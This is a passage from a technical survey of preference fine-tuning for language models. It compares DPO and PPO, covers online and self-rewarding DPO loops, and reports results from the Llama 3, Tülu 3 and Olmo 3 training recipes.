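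Judging longer PPO training by a single benchmark can be misleading. Over three epochs, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, but GSM8K scores peaked after one epoch. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a minimum word count, peaked after half an epoch. GPT-4 had labeled the preference pairs, so continued training may have fitted the model to GPT-4's preferences at the expense of other abilities.

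### What the lead costs

For the 13B model on UltraFeedback, PPO took three days on 256 TPU v3 chips, after about ten hours of reward model training. DPO took nine hours. Including reward model training, PPO took roughly nine times as long, though Ivison and colleagues used groups of either 128 or 256 chips and did not measure the relative compute exactly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts the ratio at four to eight. PPO needs about twice as much memory as DPO.

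Generating answers from the policy took more than 95% of PPO's training time. Ivison and colleagues cut a run from 60 hours to 12 by generating answers to 512 prompts at once instead of 64. But the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, which erased most of PPO's lead over DPO's 61.0 on this dataset. With the larger batch, some answers came from a slightly older version of the policy than the one being trained on them. Sampling four answers per prompt, 256 prompts at a time, recovered half the drop and took 32 hours.

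The 61.7 comes from the same setup as the 62.2 in the main comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference. If it is ordinary variation between runs, a single result can move by half a point, which is not much less than PPO's average lead of 0.7. The lead is believable more because it appeared on all five datasets than because of its size on any one of them.

Engineering effort is harder to measure. Ivison and colleagues gave unfinished answers a large negative reward, started the value model from the reward model, and had to recompute probabilities for each small batch to keep training stable. Training for more than one epoch sometimes made a run collapse. Both teams normalized advantages, but they differed on batch size. Xu and colleagues recommended 512 answers at a time and warned that 64 could harm the model, while Ivison's team got its best results with 64. Their code and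 tasks were different, so both may be right, but a newcomer could not just copy one set of values. For DPO, Ivison's team found that Zephyr's learning rate still worked best.

Zeng and colleagues describe reinforcement learning methods that are simpler than PPO and use less memory because they need no value model. In RLOO, one of these methods, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has an advantage of $6-2=4$. Zeng and colleagues also cite an argument that PPO's cautious updates are unnecessary for language models because the gradients are not that noisy. These methods still have to generate answers, though, which took most of the time in the Tülu experiments.

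For a small team, a gain of 0.7 points would rarely justify nine times the computing time and a less stable procedure, when the same effort could go into better preference pairs. A company that serves millions of users might decide otherwise, since even three days on 256 chips is little computation compared with pretraining a large model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends PPO for developers who have that kind of computing budget, whose preference data have limited coverage, or who want the model to find answers beyond those in the data. It recommends DPO for high-quality, diverse pairs and a well-matched reference model, and SimPO as the default for most practitioners.

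Zeng and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the most out of a model. Their evidence against DPO is mainly the three-answer counterexample and the 42-to-30 result on 100 dialogue prompts, and neither is strong enough to support that conclusion. The coding experiments would have been better evidence, at least for tasks with a reliable automatic check.

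### Why a reward model might help

It is odd that the two-stage method wins. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can only lose information from the preference data, and that answers sampled from the policy add no information about what people prefer. Fitting the policy directly to the data should therefore work at least as well.

They tested several explanations and found the most support for one based on the gap between generating and verifying answers. For many tasks, recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one, so a fairly simple reward model can learn to recognize good answers from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the preference pairs but aren't optimal for any simple reward model.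 This explanation fits the 2024 results. PPO's advantage was greatest in programming, where running a test is far easier than writing the program, and small in chat, where judging an answer can be nearly as hard as giving it.

Shi and colleagues, whose theory of limited models and scarce data came up among the faults of DPO, describe more exactly what makes the policy's task harder. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. A policy has to choose one token at a time, so it must also account for how the reference model would continue after each choice. If $y_t$ is not the last token, its value is

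$$q^*(y_t)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{q^*(s)/\beta}\Big],$$

where $s$ is the next token. For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole answer.

Suppose an answer has two words, and its reward is 1 if the second word is polite and 0 if not. The reference model continues politely half the time after the first word "Well", but only one time in ten after "Look". The reward model only has to detect whether the second word is polite. With $\beta=1$, the best policy must also raise the probability of "Well" relative to "Look", compared with the reference model, by a factor of $(0.5e+0.5)/(0.1e+0.9)\approx 1.59$. DPO has to learn both this shift and the preference for politeness from the preference pairs. In longer answers, such adjustments affect every token, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

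Shi and colleagues tested their theory by training GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on safety preferences. They restricted the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. DPO sampled new pairs during training in these runs. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better with an accurate reward model and a restricted policy, and DPO did better with a restricted reward model and an unrestricted policy. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 fixed pairs, an ordinary reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. Because the models were small and old, the experiments can test the direction of the predicted effects but not their size in a modern chat model.

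They also use the theory to explain earlier results. PPO's success in the programming tests fits the theory well, because the reward was exact. For the Tülu experiments, they point to the good reward models, although making those models much larger had helped only a little. They attribute DPO's win in the 2023 movie review experiment to a weak reward model, but DPO had also beaten a version of PPO that received the true rewards.

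## 2024: fresh samples and repeated rounds of DPO

In 2024, several groups kept DPO's loss but stopped using a fixed set of preference pairs. They trained the model on its own fresh answers instead, as PPO does.

### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Suppose a policy starts inventing references in its answers halfway through training. If no answer in the dataset does this, no preference pair penalizes it, and the loss can keep falling as the invented references become more common. The growing length of DPO models' answers, which Park and colleagues had studied, was a real example.

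*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the mismatch between the dataset's answers and the policy's own into two parts. The first exists before training begins, because other models wrote the answers in the dataset. SFT on those answers reduces it. The second grows during training, because the policy changes while the dataset stays fixed.

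### Sampling, scoring and training in a loop

The remedy is a loop:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model scores the answers, or a language model acting as judge compares them.
3. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest score the rejected one. (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, call this the conventional practice.)
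4. A training step on these pairs updates the policy with the DPO loss.
5. The updated policy writes the answers for the next batch.

Online DPO repeats the loop at every training step. Iterative DPO collects pairs for thousands of prompts and trains on all of them before sampling again, so its data become slightly off-policy within each round. According to the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company 01.AI first ran ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, then ran two rounds with 16 fresh answers per prompt. Because the pairs were ready before each round of training, the company could still compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, as in ordinary DPO.

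Versions of the loop also differ in their reference model. Guo and colleagues kept the original SFT model throughout, while *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a loop that makes the current policy the new reference model in each round. Resetting the reference model weakens the KL penalty. If the reward $r$ stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, each round multiplies an answer's probability by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, before normalization. After $T$ rounds,

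$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the same as one round with $\beta/T$. In the three-answer example from the derivation of DPO, one round at $\beta=0.1$ gives answer C a probability of 34%. Five rounds amount to $\beta=0.02$ and give it 98%.

The loop restores much of what DPO had removed from RLHF:

| Component | DPO on fixed pairs | Online or iterative DPO | PPO |
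|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward model or judge | no | yes | yes |
| Sampling from the policy | no | yes | yes |
| Labels or scores for new answers | no | yes | yes |
| Value model | no | no | yes |
| Policy-gradient update | no | no | yes |

The last row needs explanation. When the policy generates its own training data, changing its parameters also changes which answers it generates. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO account for this effect. Guo and colleagues ignore it and treat each labeled pair as if it came from a fixed dataset, so the gradient is the same as in ordinary DPO.

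*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places online DPO between DPO and PPO in complexity. Its computing time may be closer to PPO's, because it also generates answers during training. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, PPO spent nearly all its training time on that step.

### Online DPO with an AI annotator

Fresh samples also have to be labeled. Guo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, saw a visible change in their model's behavior after about 2,000 steps, which took 256,000 samples. People could not judge that many answers while a training run waits, so the team used a language model as the annotator. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest version of a Google model, and the annotator was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and the annotator compared them in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position.

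On Reddit summaries, ordinary DPO's win rate against the SFT model fell sharply after about 3,500 steps. Online DPO overtook it after 4,000 steps and kept improving. The team picked the best checkpoint of each method and asked three human raters to compare the checkpoints' answers on three tasks.

| Task | Online DPO wins (%) | Tie (%) | Ordinary DPO wins (%) | Quality, online (1–5) | Quality, ordinary (1–5) |
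|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 | 4.41 | 3.57 |

These differences are large, but the two methods also used different labels. Ordinary DPO learned from human judgments collected years earlier, while online DPO learned from PaLM 2-L's judgments. A further experiment on the summaries, with Gemini Pro as judge, shows how much the difference in labels mattered.

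| Annotator for online DPO | Wins against SFT (%) | Wins against ordinary DPO (%) | Wins against RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS (same size as the policy) | 82.3 | 35.8 | 50.4 |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9 | 46.7 | 63.9 |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2 | 82.1 | 87.5 |

Online DPO lost to ordinary DPO when the annotator was no larger than the policy. Fresh samples evidently did not make up for weaker judgments, at least on this task. On helpfulness, however, online DPO with a PaLM 2-S policy and the smaller PaLM 2-XS as annotator beat ordinary DPO, winning 59.4% of comparisons.

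The type of scorer also mattered. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with a fixed reward model, which they had trained for a reinforcement learning baseline. The resulting model beat that baseline but won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the version that used PaLM 2-L directly. They attribute this to the reward model's fixed training data, which resemble the policy's answers less as training continues. PaLM 2-L may also have been a better judge.

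Models trained with online DPO wrote longer answers than those trained with the other methods, but human raters still scored their summaries higher than others of similar length. Length is easy to control when the annotator follows instructions. When the team told the annotator to prefer "helpful and very short" answers, the average length on the helpfulness task fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and quality fell from 4.08 to 3.26, just above the SFT model's 3.19.

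### When fresh samples matter

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked when on-policy data help. They suspected that this depends on how likely the reference model already is to write good answers.

To test this, they designed tasks whose true reward depended only on the answer's length. In one, shorter was always better, so the best answers were ones the reference model rarely wrote. In another, the best length was 203 tokens, the average in the data. A third also rewarded short answers, but 95% of the answers in its preference data were artificially cut short, so the data differed from what the reference model would write.

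On-policy DPO beat PPO, on-policy supervised methods and DPO on fixed pairs in both tasks that rewarded short answers. When answers of typical length scored best, all the methods did about equally well. A team whose SFT model already writes roughly the right kind of answer may therefore gain little from sampling new ones.

The reward model in these tasks had learned from the same preference pairs that ordinary DPO used, so the loop added no new information about preferences. It helped because each round compared answers from the current policy. Suppose the policy writes answers of 150 to 250 tokens, and the first pairs teach it to prefer shorter ones. It may then write answers of 100 to 200 tokens, which the next pairs compare. A fixed dataset with few answers under 150 tokens gives little guidance below that length.

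The results for on-policy DPO come from these length tasks. IPO showed similar results on a toy problem with ten-token answers. Tajwar and colleagues also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on more realistic preferences, and in that test fresher samples improved two other on-policy methods. They warn that on-policy DPO will not always beat PPO.

### A model that grades itself

In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University removed the separate scorer and had the policy grade its own answers (*Self-Rewarding Language Models*). They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 OpenAssistant conversations and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer from 0 to 5.

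A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, then wrote new prompts. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt and graded every answer three times, and the team averaged the grades. The highest-graded and lowest-graded answers formed a pair unless their grades were equal. The first round of DPO used 3,964 pairs, and the second used 6,942 new pairs from the improved model.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (win %) | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench | MT-Bench, math, code and reasoning | Agreement with human rankings (%) |
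|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.9 | 1,092 | 6.78 | 3.83 | 78.7 |
| After one round | 15.4 | 1,552 | 7.01 | 4.05 | 80.4 |
| After two rounds | 20.4 | 2,552 | 7.25 | 4.17 | 81.7 |

The AlpacaEval win rate doubled, but the answers became 2.3 times as long, a much larger increase than in the Tülu 2 models. Yuan and colleagues reported that their final model beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4. That lead would probably have disappeared under AlpacaEval's later correction for length, which nearly doubled GPT-4's score.

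Most of the improvement in grading came from the grading examples used in SFT, which raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding added only three points. Accuracy on other tasks fell between SFT and the last round, from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

Some of the gain in chat was probably real, because the researchers preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. But they were judging their own project, and people like longer answers too. They called the results preliminary and left open whether a model could learn to exploit its own grading. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that such methods do poorly in mathematics and proposes grading individual steps of a solution instead.

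### Llama 3

Meta used repeated rounds of DPO on a much larger scale for Llama 3, whose biggest model has 405 billion parameters. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, there were six rounds, which went roughly like this:

1. Annotators talked with several recent models and, at each turn, compared answers from two of them.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
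3. The best recent chat model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. This is rejection sampling, which Meta had also used for Llama 2.
4. SFT trained the pretrained model on these answers, together with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated data.
5. DPO trained the resulting model, mainly on the newest comparisons.
6. Meta averaged the parameters of models from runs with different data or settings.

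Human annotators supplied the preferences for DPO, while the reward model chose the answers for SFT. Earlier models had written the answers in the preference pairs, so the pairs were not strictly on-policy, but they were much closer to the current policy than UltraFeedback had been to Zephyr. For some prompts, annotators edited the better answer, which gave three ranked answers. Meta discarded pairs in which the annotator thought one answer was only slightly better.

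Meta made two changes to the loss. First, it left out formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO tries to make them more and less likely at the same time. When the loss included them, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

The second change was an SFT term on the chosen answer, to keep it from losing probability:

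$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w).$$

In the worked example of likelihood displacement, the DPO loss decreased by 0.11 while the chosen answer's log-probability fell from −38 to −45. If the SFT term is summed over tokens, that fall in log-probability would add $0.2\times 7=1.4$ to the combined loss, so training would no longer favor this change.

Meta kept $\beta$ at the usual 0.1 but used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 20 times Zephyr's. DPO evidently did not always need the low rate that had seemed essential in 2023, though Meta's data, loss and model were all different.

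Meta, which had used PPO for Llama 2, tried it again for Llama 3 but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions. Meta published no scores for this comparison, so it is weaker evidence about the algorithms than the controlled studies in which PPO performed slightly better. It does show that a company with ample computing power chose DPO partly for its performance. But Meta's version still used a reward model, large-scale sampling and new human labels in every round, so it was much more complex than the procedure that had attracted small teams.

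### Choosing prompts and pairs

If generating and scoring answers takes most of the time, a developer can save money by using fewer prompts. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found that iterative DPO improved by about 3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when they trained on only a quarter of the new pairs. They prefer pairs in which one answer is clearly better according to several scorers, including DPO's implicit reward. If two scorers give probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the chosen answer is better, the combined probability is

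$$\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 combine to 0.93, but 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.5, which moves the pair down the list. Such disagreements are not rare. Deng and colleagues found that even when one strong reward model rated two answers as the best and worst of several, another of similar quality could show no clear preference between them.

Their method saves training time, but the policy must first write answers to every prompt. DOTA, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), selects prompts before generating most of the answers. It chooses pairs that would produce a large gradient, which means the policy has not yet learned them. Computing that gradient exactly requires both the policy and the reference model, but the two can stay close together in online training, so DOTA leaves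 out the reference model and estimates the gradient's size from the policy's probabilities in a single pass. With three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and 13 test tasks, it cut total computation to about a third without lowering performance.

A pair that is too hard for the model can also produce a large gradient. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (ICML 2025) reports that removing overly difficult examples raised DPO's win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 9% to 16%. The two findings are compatible if the most useful pairs are ones the model has not learned but could. Gradient size alone may not distinguish these from pairs the model cannot learn.

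*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with a method that picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, and then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The selective method did not consistently improve win rate, and it made each cycle of labeling and training take about 20 times as long. The paper tested only one such method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the result does not rule out DOTA's savings.

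Careful selection makes more sense when people do the labeling. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as a problem of experimental design, because extra answers are easy to generate but human judgments are expensive. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin et al. (2026) use the model being trained to choose what to label, and report better results than earlier selection methods.

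### Learning the scorer's mistakes

Repeated sampling creates a problem that a fixed dataset does not have. Suppose 16 answers to a prompt are equally good, and a reward model scores them with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be about 1.8 too high and the lowest about 1.8 too low. If those two answers form a preference pair, one will look clearly better even though the gap between their scores is entirely error.

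Random errors largely cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias remains because it affects every pair in the same direction. The next round then starts from a policy that has already learned the bias. This may be why the self-rewarding model's answers became so long.

Oh and colleagues ran online DPO with a deliberately weak judge, a small language model called DeBERTa. In the harmlessness tests, the trained policies often won more than 90% of comparisons with the SFT model according to that judge, yet some lost more than ten points of accuracy on standard benchmarks. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, the accuracy losses were smaller, but the policies also improved less over the SFT model, and win rates for one of them stayed at around 50% to 60%.

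The damage also varied greatly from run to run. Gemma-2B lost an average of 12 points with DeBERTa and random selection, with a standard deviation of 14, because some runs collapsed and others did not. Here the slow selection method kept the average loss below half a point. A developer who ran the loop once and looked only at the win rate could easily miss a collapse.

A model that grades itself has no outside check. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* studies a simple version in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. If each round reaches its optimum, the new policy is proportional to the old one raised to the power $1+1/\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and two possible answers, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31% after one round, and 84% and 16% after two. This helps if the more likely answer is right, but if it is wrong, the model becomes more confident in its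 mistake.

One response is to keep training the judge. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also evaluates its own judgments and learns from pairs of better and worse ones. The method includes a correction for length bias. The judge now changes during training, but every judgment still comes from the same model that is being trained.

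Checks from outside the model are more reliable where they exist. For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute tried online DPO on math problems and got little or no improvement on GSM8K and worse results on the harder MATH benchmark. Meta found that training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the model's own programming answers did not help and could make it worse. Meta then had the model write tests for its programs, ran them, and sent the errors back for correction. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision, and Meta used a dialogue for SFT only if it passed every check.

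## Late 2024 to 2026: DPO as one stage among several

From late 2024, developers of open models increasingly used both DPO and reinforcement learning, one after the other. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which had built Tülu 2, documented two such recipes in full, Tülu 3 in November 2024 and Olmo 3 a year later. The scores it published after every stage show how much DPO contributed. Meanwhile, the largest developers moved most of their effort to reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025, had no DPO stage.

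### Tülu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They ran SFT on about 940,000 prompts, then DPO on about 271,000 pairs for the 8B model and 334,000 for the 70B model, and finished with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

The team made the pairs by following UltraFeedback's procedure with newer models and GPT-4o as the judge. In one subset of 19,444 pairs, the Tülu 3 SFT model wrote one of the two answers. Such on-policy pairs improved the average score. More pairs helped only if they came with new prompts. Recombining UltraFeedback's answers into 383,000 pairs did no better than the original 64,000.

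The loss was length-normalized DPO. It keeps DPO's reference model but divides each answer's implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$, which is $\beta$ times its log-ratio, by the answer's length in tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\Big)\Big]$$

The team set $\beta$ to 5, which is much larger than the usual 0.1 but mostly offsets the division by answer length. In the worked example from the derivation of DPO, the log-ratios were +2 for the chosen answer and −8 for the rejected one. If the chosen answer has 50 tokens and the rejected one 40, the margin is $5\times 2/50+5\times 8/40=1.2$, close to the 1.0 of ordinary DPO. If both answers have 500 tokens, the margin is only 0.1. Long answers therefore no longer reach a large margin just because many small changes add up.

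Lambert and colleagues chose this loss after testing several on an early SFT model with UltraFeedback. The table lists the better of two runs each for SimPO and PPO, the only run of ordinary DPO, and three of the six runs of the length-normalized version.

| Method | β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 52.9 |
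| PPO | 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 55.5 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

Ordinary DPO, run with exactly Zephyr's settings and data, left this newer model slightly worse than before. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the SFT model, but it isn't clear that the different loss caused the improvement. Cutting training from three epochs to one raised the length-normalized score by 3.9 points, and ordinary DPO had no one-epoch run.

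Later in the project, the team compared DPO with PPO on the same preference data. PPO's average score was slightly lower, but its reward model had not been tuned. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about four hours on one, so the team used DPO for preference training and kept reinforcement learning for the last stage.

### What each stage added to Tülu 3

The average for the 405B model covers a slightly different set of tests from the other two. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks.

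| Model and stage | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, SFT | 60.6 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| 8B, + DPO | 64.7 | 33.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 42.0 | 83.9 | 87.2 |
| 8B, + RLVR | 65.1 | 34.5 | 82.4 | 87.6 | 43.7 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| 70B, SFT | 72.6 | 26.3 | 82.1 | 91.1 | 53.7 | 92.9 | 94.4 |
| 70B, + DPO | 76.2 | 49.6 | 82.6 | 93.5 | 62.3 | 92.4 | 89.0 |
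| 70B, + RLVR | 76.2 | 49.8 | 83.2 | 93.5 | 63.0 | 92.4 | 88.3 |
| 405B, SFT | 77.5 | 30.4 | 82.4 | 93.6 | 63.4 | 95.7 | 87.7 |
| 405B, + DPO | 79.6 | 49.8 | 85.0 | 94.2 | 59.9 | 97.2 | 85.5 |
| 405B, + RLVR | 80.7 | 51.4 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 67.3 | 95.9 | 86.7 |

DPO accounts for most of the improvement after SFT: 4.1 of 4.5 points at 8B, all 3.6 at 70B, and 2.1 of 3.2 at 405B. AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges answers from a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences, accounts for 43% of DPO's gain at 8B, 54% at 70B and 89% at 405B. On the other nine tests, DPO improved the 405B model by only 0.3 points on average.

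The small model improved more broadly. Its MATH score rose by more than ten points, while the 405B model's fell by 3.5. Safety scores fell after DPO at all three sizes.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In RLVR, a program takes the place of the reward model. It might extract the final number from a math solution and compare it with the known answer, or count the paragraphs in a reply when the user asked for exactly three. The objective is otherwise that of RLHF, with this reward:

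$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Lambert and colleagues gave the method its name, though others had already trained models on checked answers. For Tülu 3, they used PPO with about 30,000 prompts. Half were the training questions from GSM8K and MATH, and half were instructions with the kinds of constraints that IFEval tests. Unsurprisingly, the clearest gains were on those three tests, especially MATH, where the 405B model improved by 7.4 points.

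Only the reward has changed, so the formula for the best policy still holds. Before normalization, it multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by the same factor, $e^{10/\beta}$. The final 8B run used $\beta=0.05$, which makes the factor $e^{200}$. The best policy therefore gives almost no probability to wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers the same as in the reference model.

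A developer could also use the program to label pairs for DPO, marking a correct answer as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. But such labels are unanimous, and Azar and colleagues showed that the DPO loss has no minimum in that case. Likelihood displacement can also make correct answers rarer, as in this invented example with three possible solutions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
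| Probability of A (correct, chosen) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of B (wrong, rejected) | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Probability of C (wrong, not in the pair) | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.567 |
| Average RLVR reward | 2.0 | 1.0 |

DPO's loss has fallen because the rejected answer, B, lost proportionally more probability than the preferred answer, A, but the model now solves the problem half as often. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the average reward can rise only if the model gets more answers right.

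### Why a preference says little about math, code and long tasks

A preference pair records which of two answers is better, but not whether either is correct. If both are wrong, DPO still raises the probability of one relative to the other. If both are correct, the model can only learn about presentation. Preference pairs are valuable for letters or summaries, which have no fixed standard, but they waste information when a program could have checked the answer.

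Tülu 3 tested preference pairs made specifically for math, coding and instruction following. The math and coding pairs didn't improve the scores they targeted, and they slightly lowered the overall average.

The instruction pairs did help, perhaps because of how the team built them. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, and the answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected answer to the original. If the original asked for exactly three paragraphs, the rejected answer might have four. The two answers then differed on a constraint the original prompt had set, which left little doubt about which one was right.

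Long agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, make the problem worse. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University on November 20, Lambert (2026) showed data from a production run at Microsoft AI. The median software engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with two minutes and one turn for an instruction-following task.

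If one such attempt succeeds and another fails, DPO would raise the probability of every step in the successful attempt, including mistakes that the model later corrected, and lower that of every step in the failed one, including the sensible ones. RLVR has the same difficulty with a single attempt, since it also has only one result for 249 turns. But it samples many attempts from the current policy, so a step that is equally common in successes and failures doesn't consistently become more or less likely. A fixed pair doesn't allow this averaging, and it can't cover the new errors and tool outputs that the model encounters as its behavior changes. Online DPO would reduce both problems, but it requires the developer to sample new attempts, as RLVR does.

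RLVR has a weakness of its own: it needs some attempts to succeed. Olmo 3 suggests that DPO can help with this.

### Olmo 3: learning from a strong and a weak model

Ai2 announced Olmo 3, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, on November 20, 2025. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the models, both versions share an SFT stage on written-out reasoning. Think then goes through DPO and RLVR, while Instruct has a second SFT stage before DPO and RLVR.

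In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained the Think models on about 2.3 million SFT examples, most of them containing reasoning generated by other open models. But further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model from Alibaba, made the Olmo model worse.

The team also used the same answers as the chosen half of preference pairs. For each of 200,000 prompts, it paired an answer from Qwen3 32B with a rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth the size. The team assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without having a person or judge model compare the two. DPO on these pairs improved the model, even though SFT on the chosen answers had harmed it.

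To see how this is possible, suppose that on an invented scale for careful reasoning, Olmo's answers score 6, Qwen3 32B's score 5 and Qwen3 0.6B's score 1. SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers pulls Olmo from 6 toward 5. DPO learns from the difference between the two Qwen models' answers, which points toward more careful reasoning, so it can push Olmo above 6. Habits that the two Qwen models share, such as favorite phrases, largely cancel out in that difference.

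Ettinger and colleagues call this delta learning, after earlier work by Geng and colleagues. Its premise is that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either one. Zephyr's team had done nearly the opposite, rejecting a random answer instead of the worst one so that the pairs wouldn't be too easy. Olmo 3 shows that good chosen answers alone were not enough. It doesn't show whether the gap or the quality of the chosen answer matters more, because its chosen answers also came from a strong model.

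The table shows results for the 7B Think model. The last row is the plain average of all 17 tests in the report.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest math) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
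| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Average of 17 tests | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |

DPO added 2.2 points on average and RLVR added 2.8. More than half of RLVR's gain came from the two instruction-following tests, where it added 12 to 13 points on each of them. On the other 15 tests, DPO added more than RLVR, 2.7 points compared with 1.4.

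The LiveCodeBench result is the most surprising, because nearly all of the improvement came from DPO. Preference pairs can evidently teach some programming, at least when one of the two models that wrote the answers reasons far better than the other. This limits the argument for checking answers but doesn't contradict it, because a developer with access to a much stronger model has information that an ordinary preference label lacks. AlpacaEval accounts for about 18% of DPO's gain here, much less than it did for Tülu 3.

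### How DPO can prepare a model for reinforcement learning

Ettinger and colleagues also say that the preference stage prepares the model for RLVR. Their reinforcement learning method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, like RLOO, compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. If the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. The Olmo team removed such groups from training.

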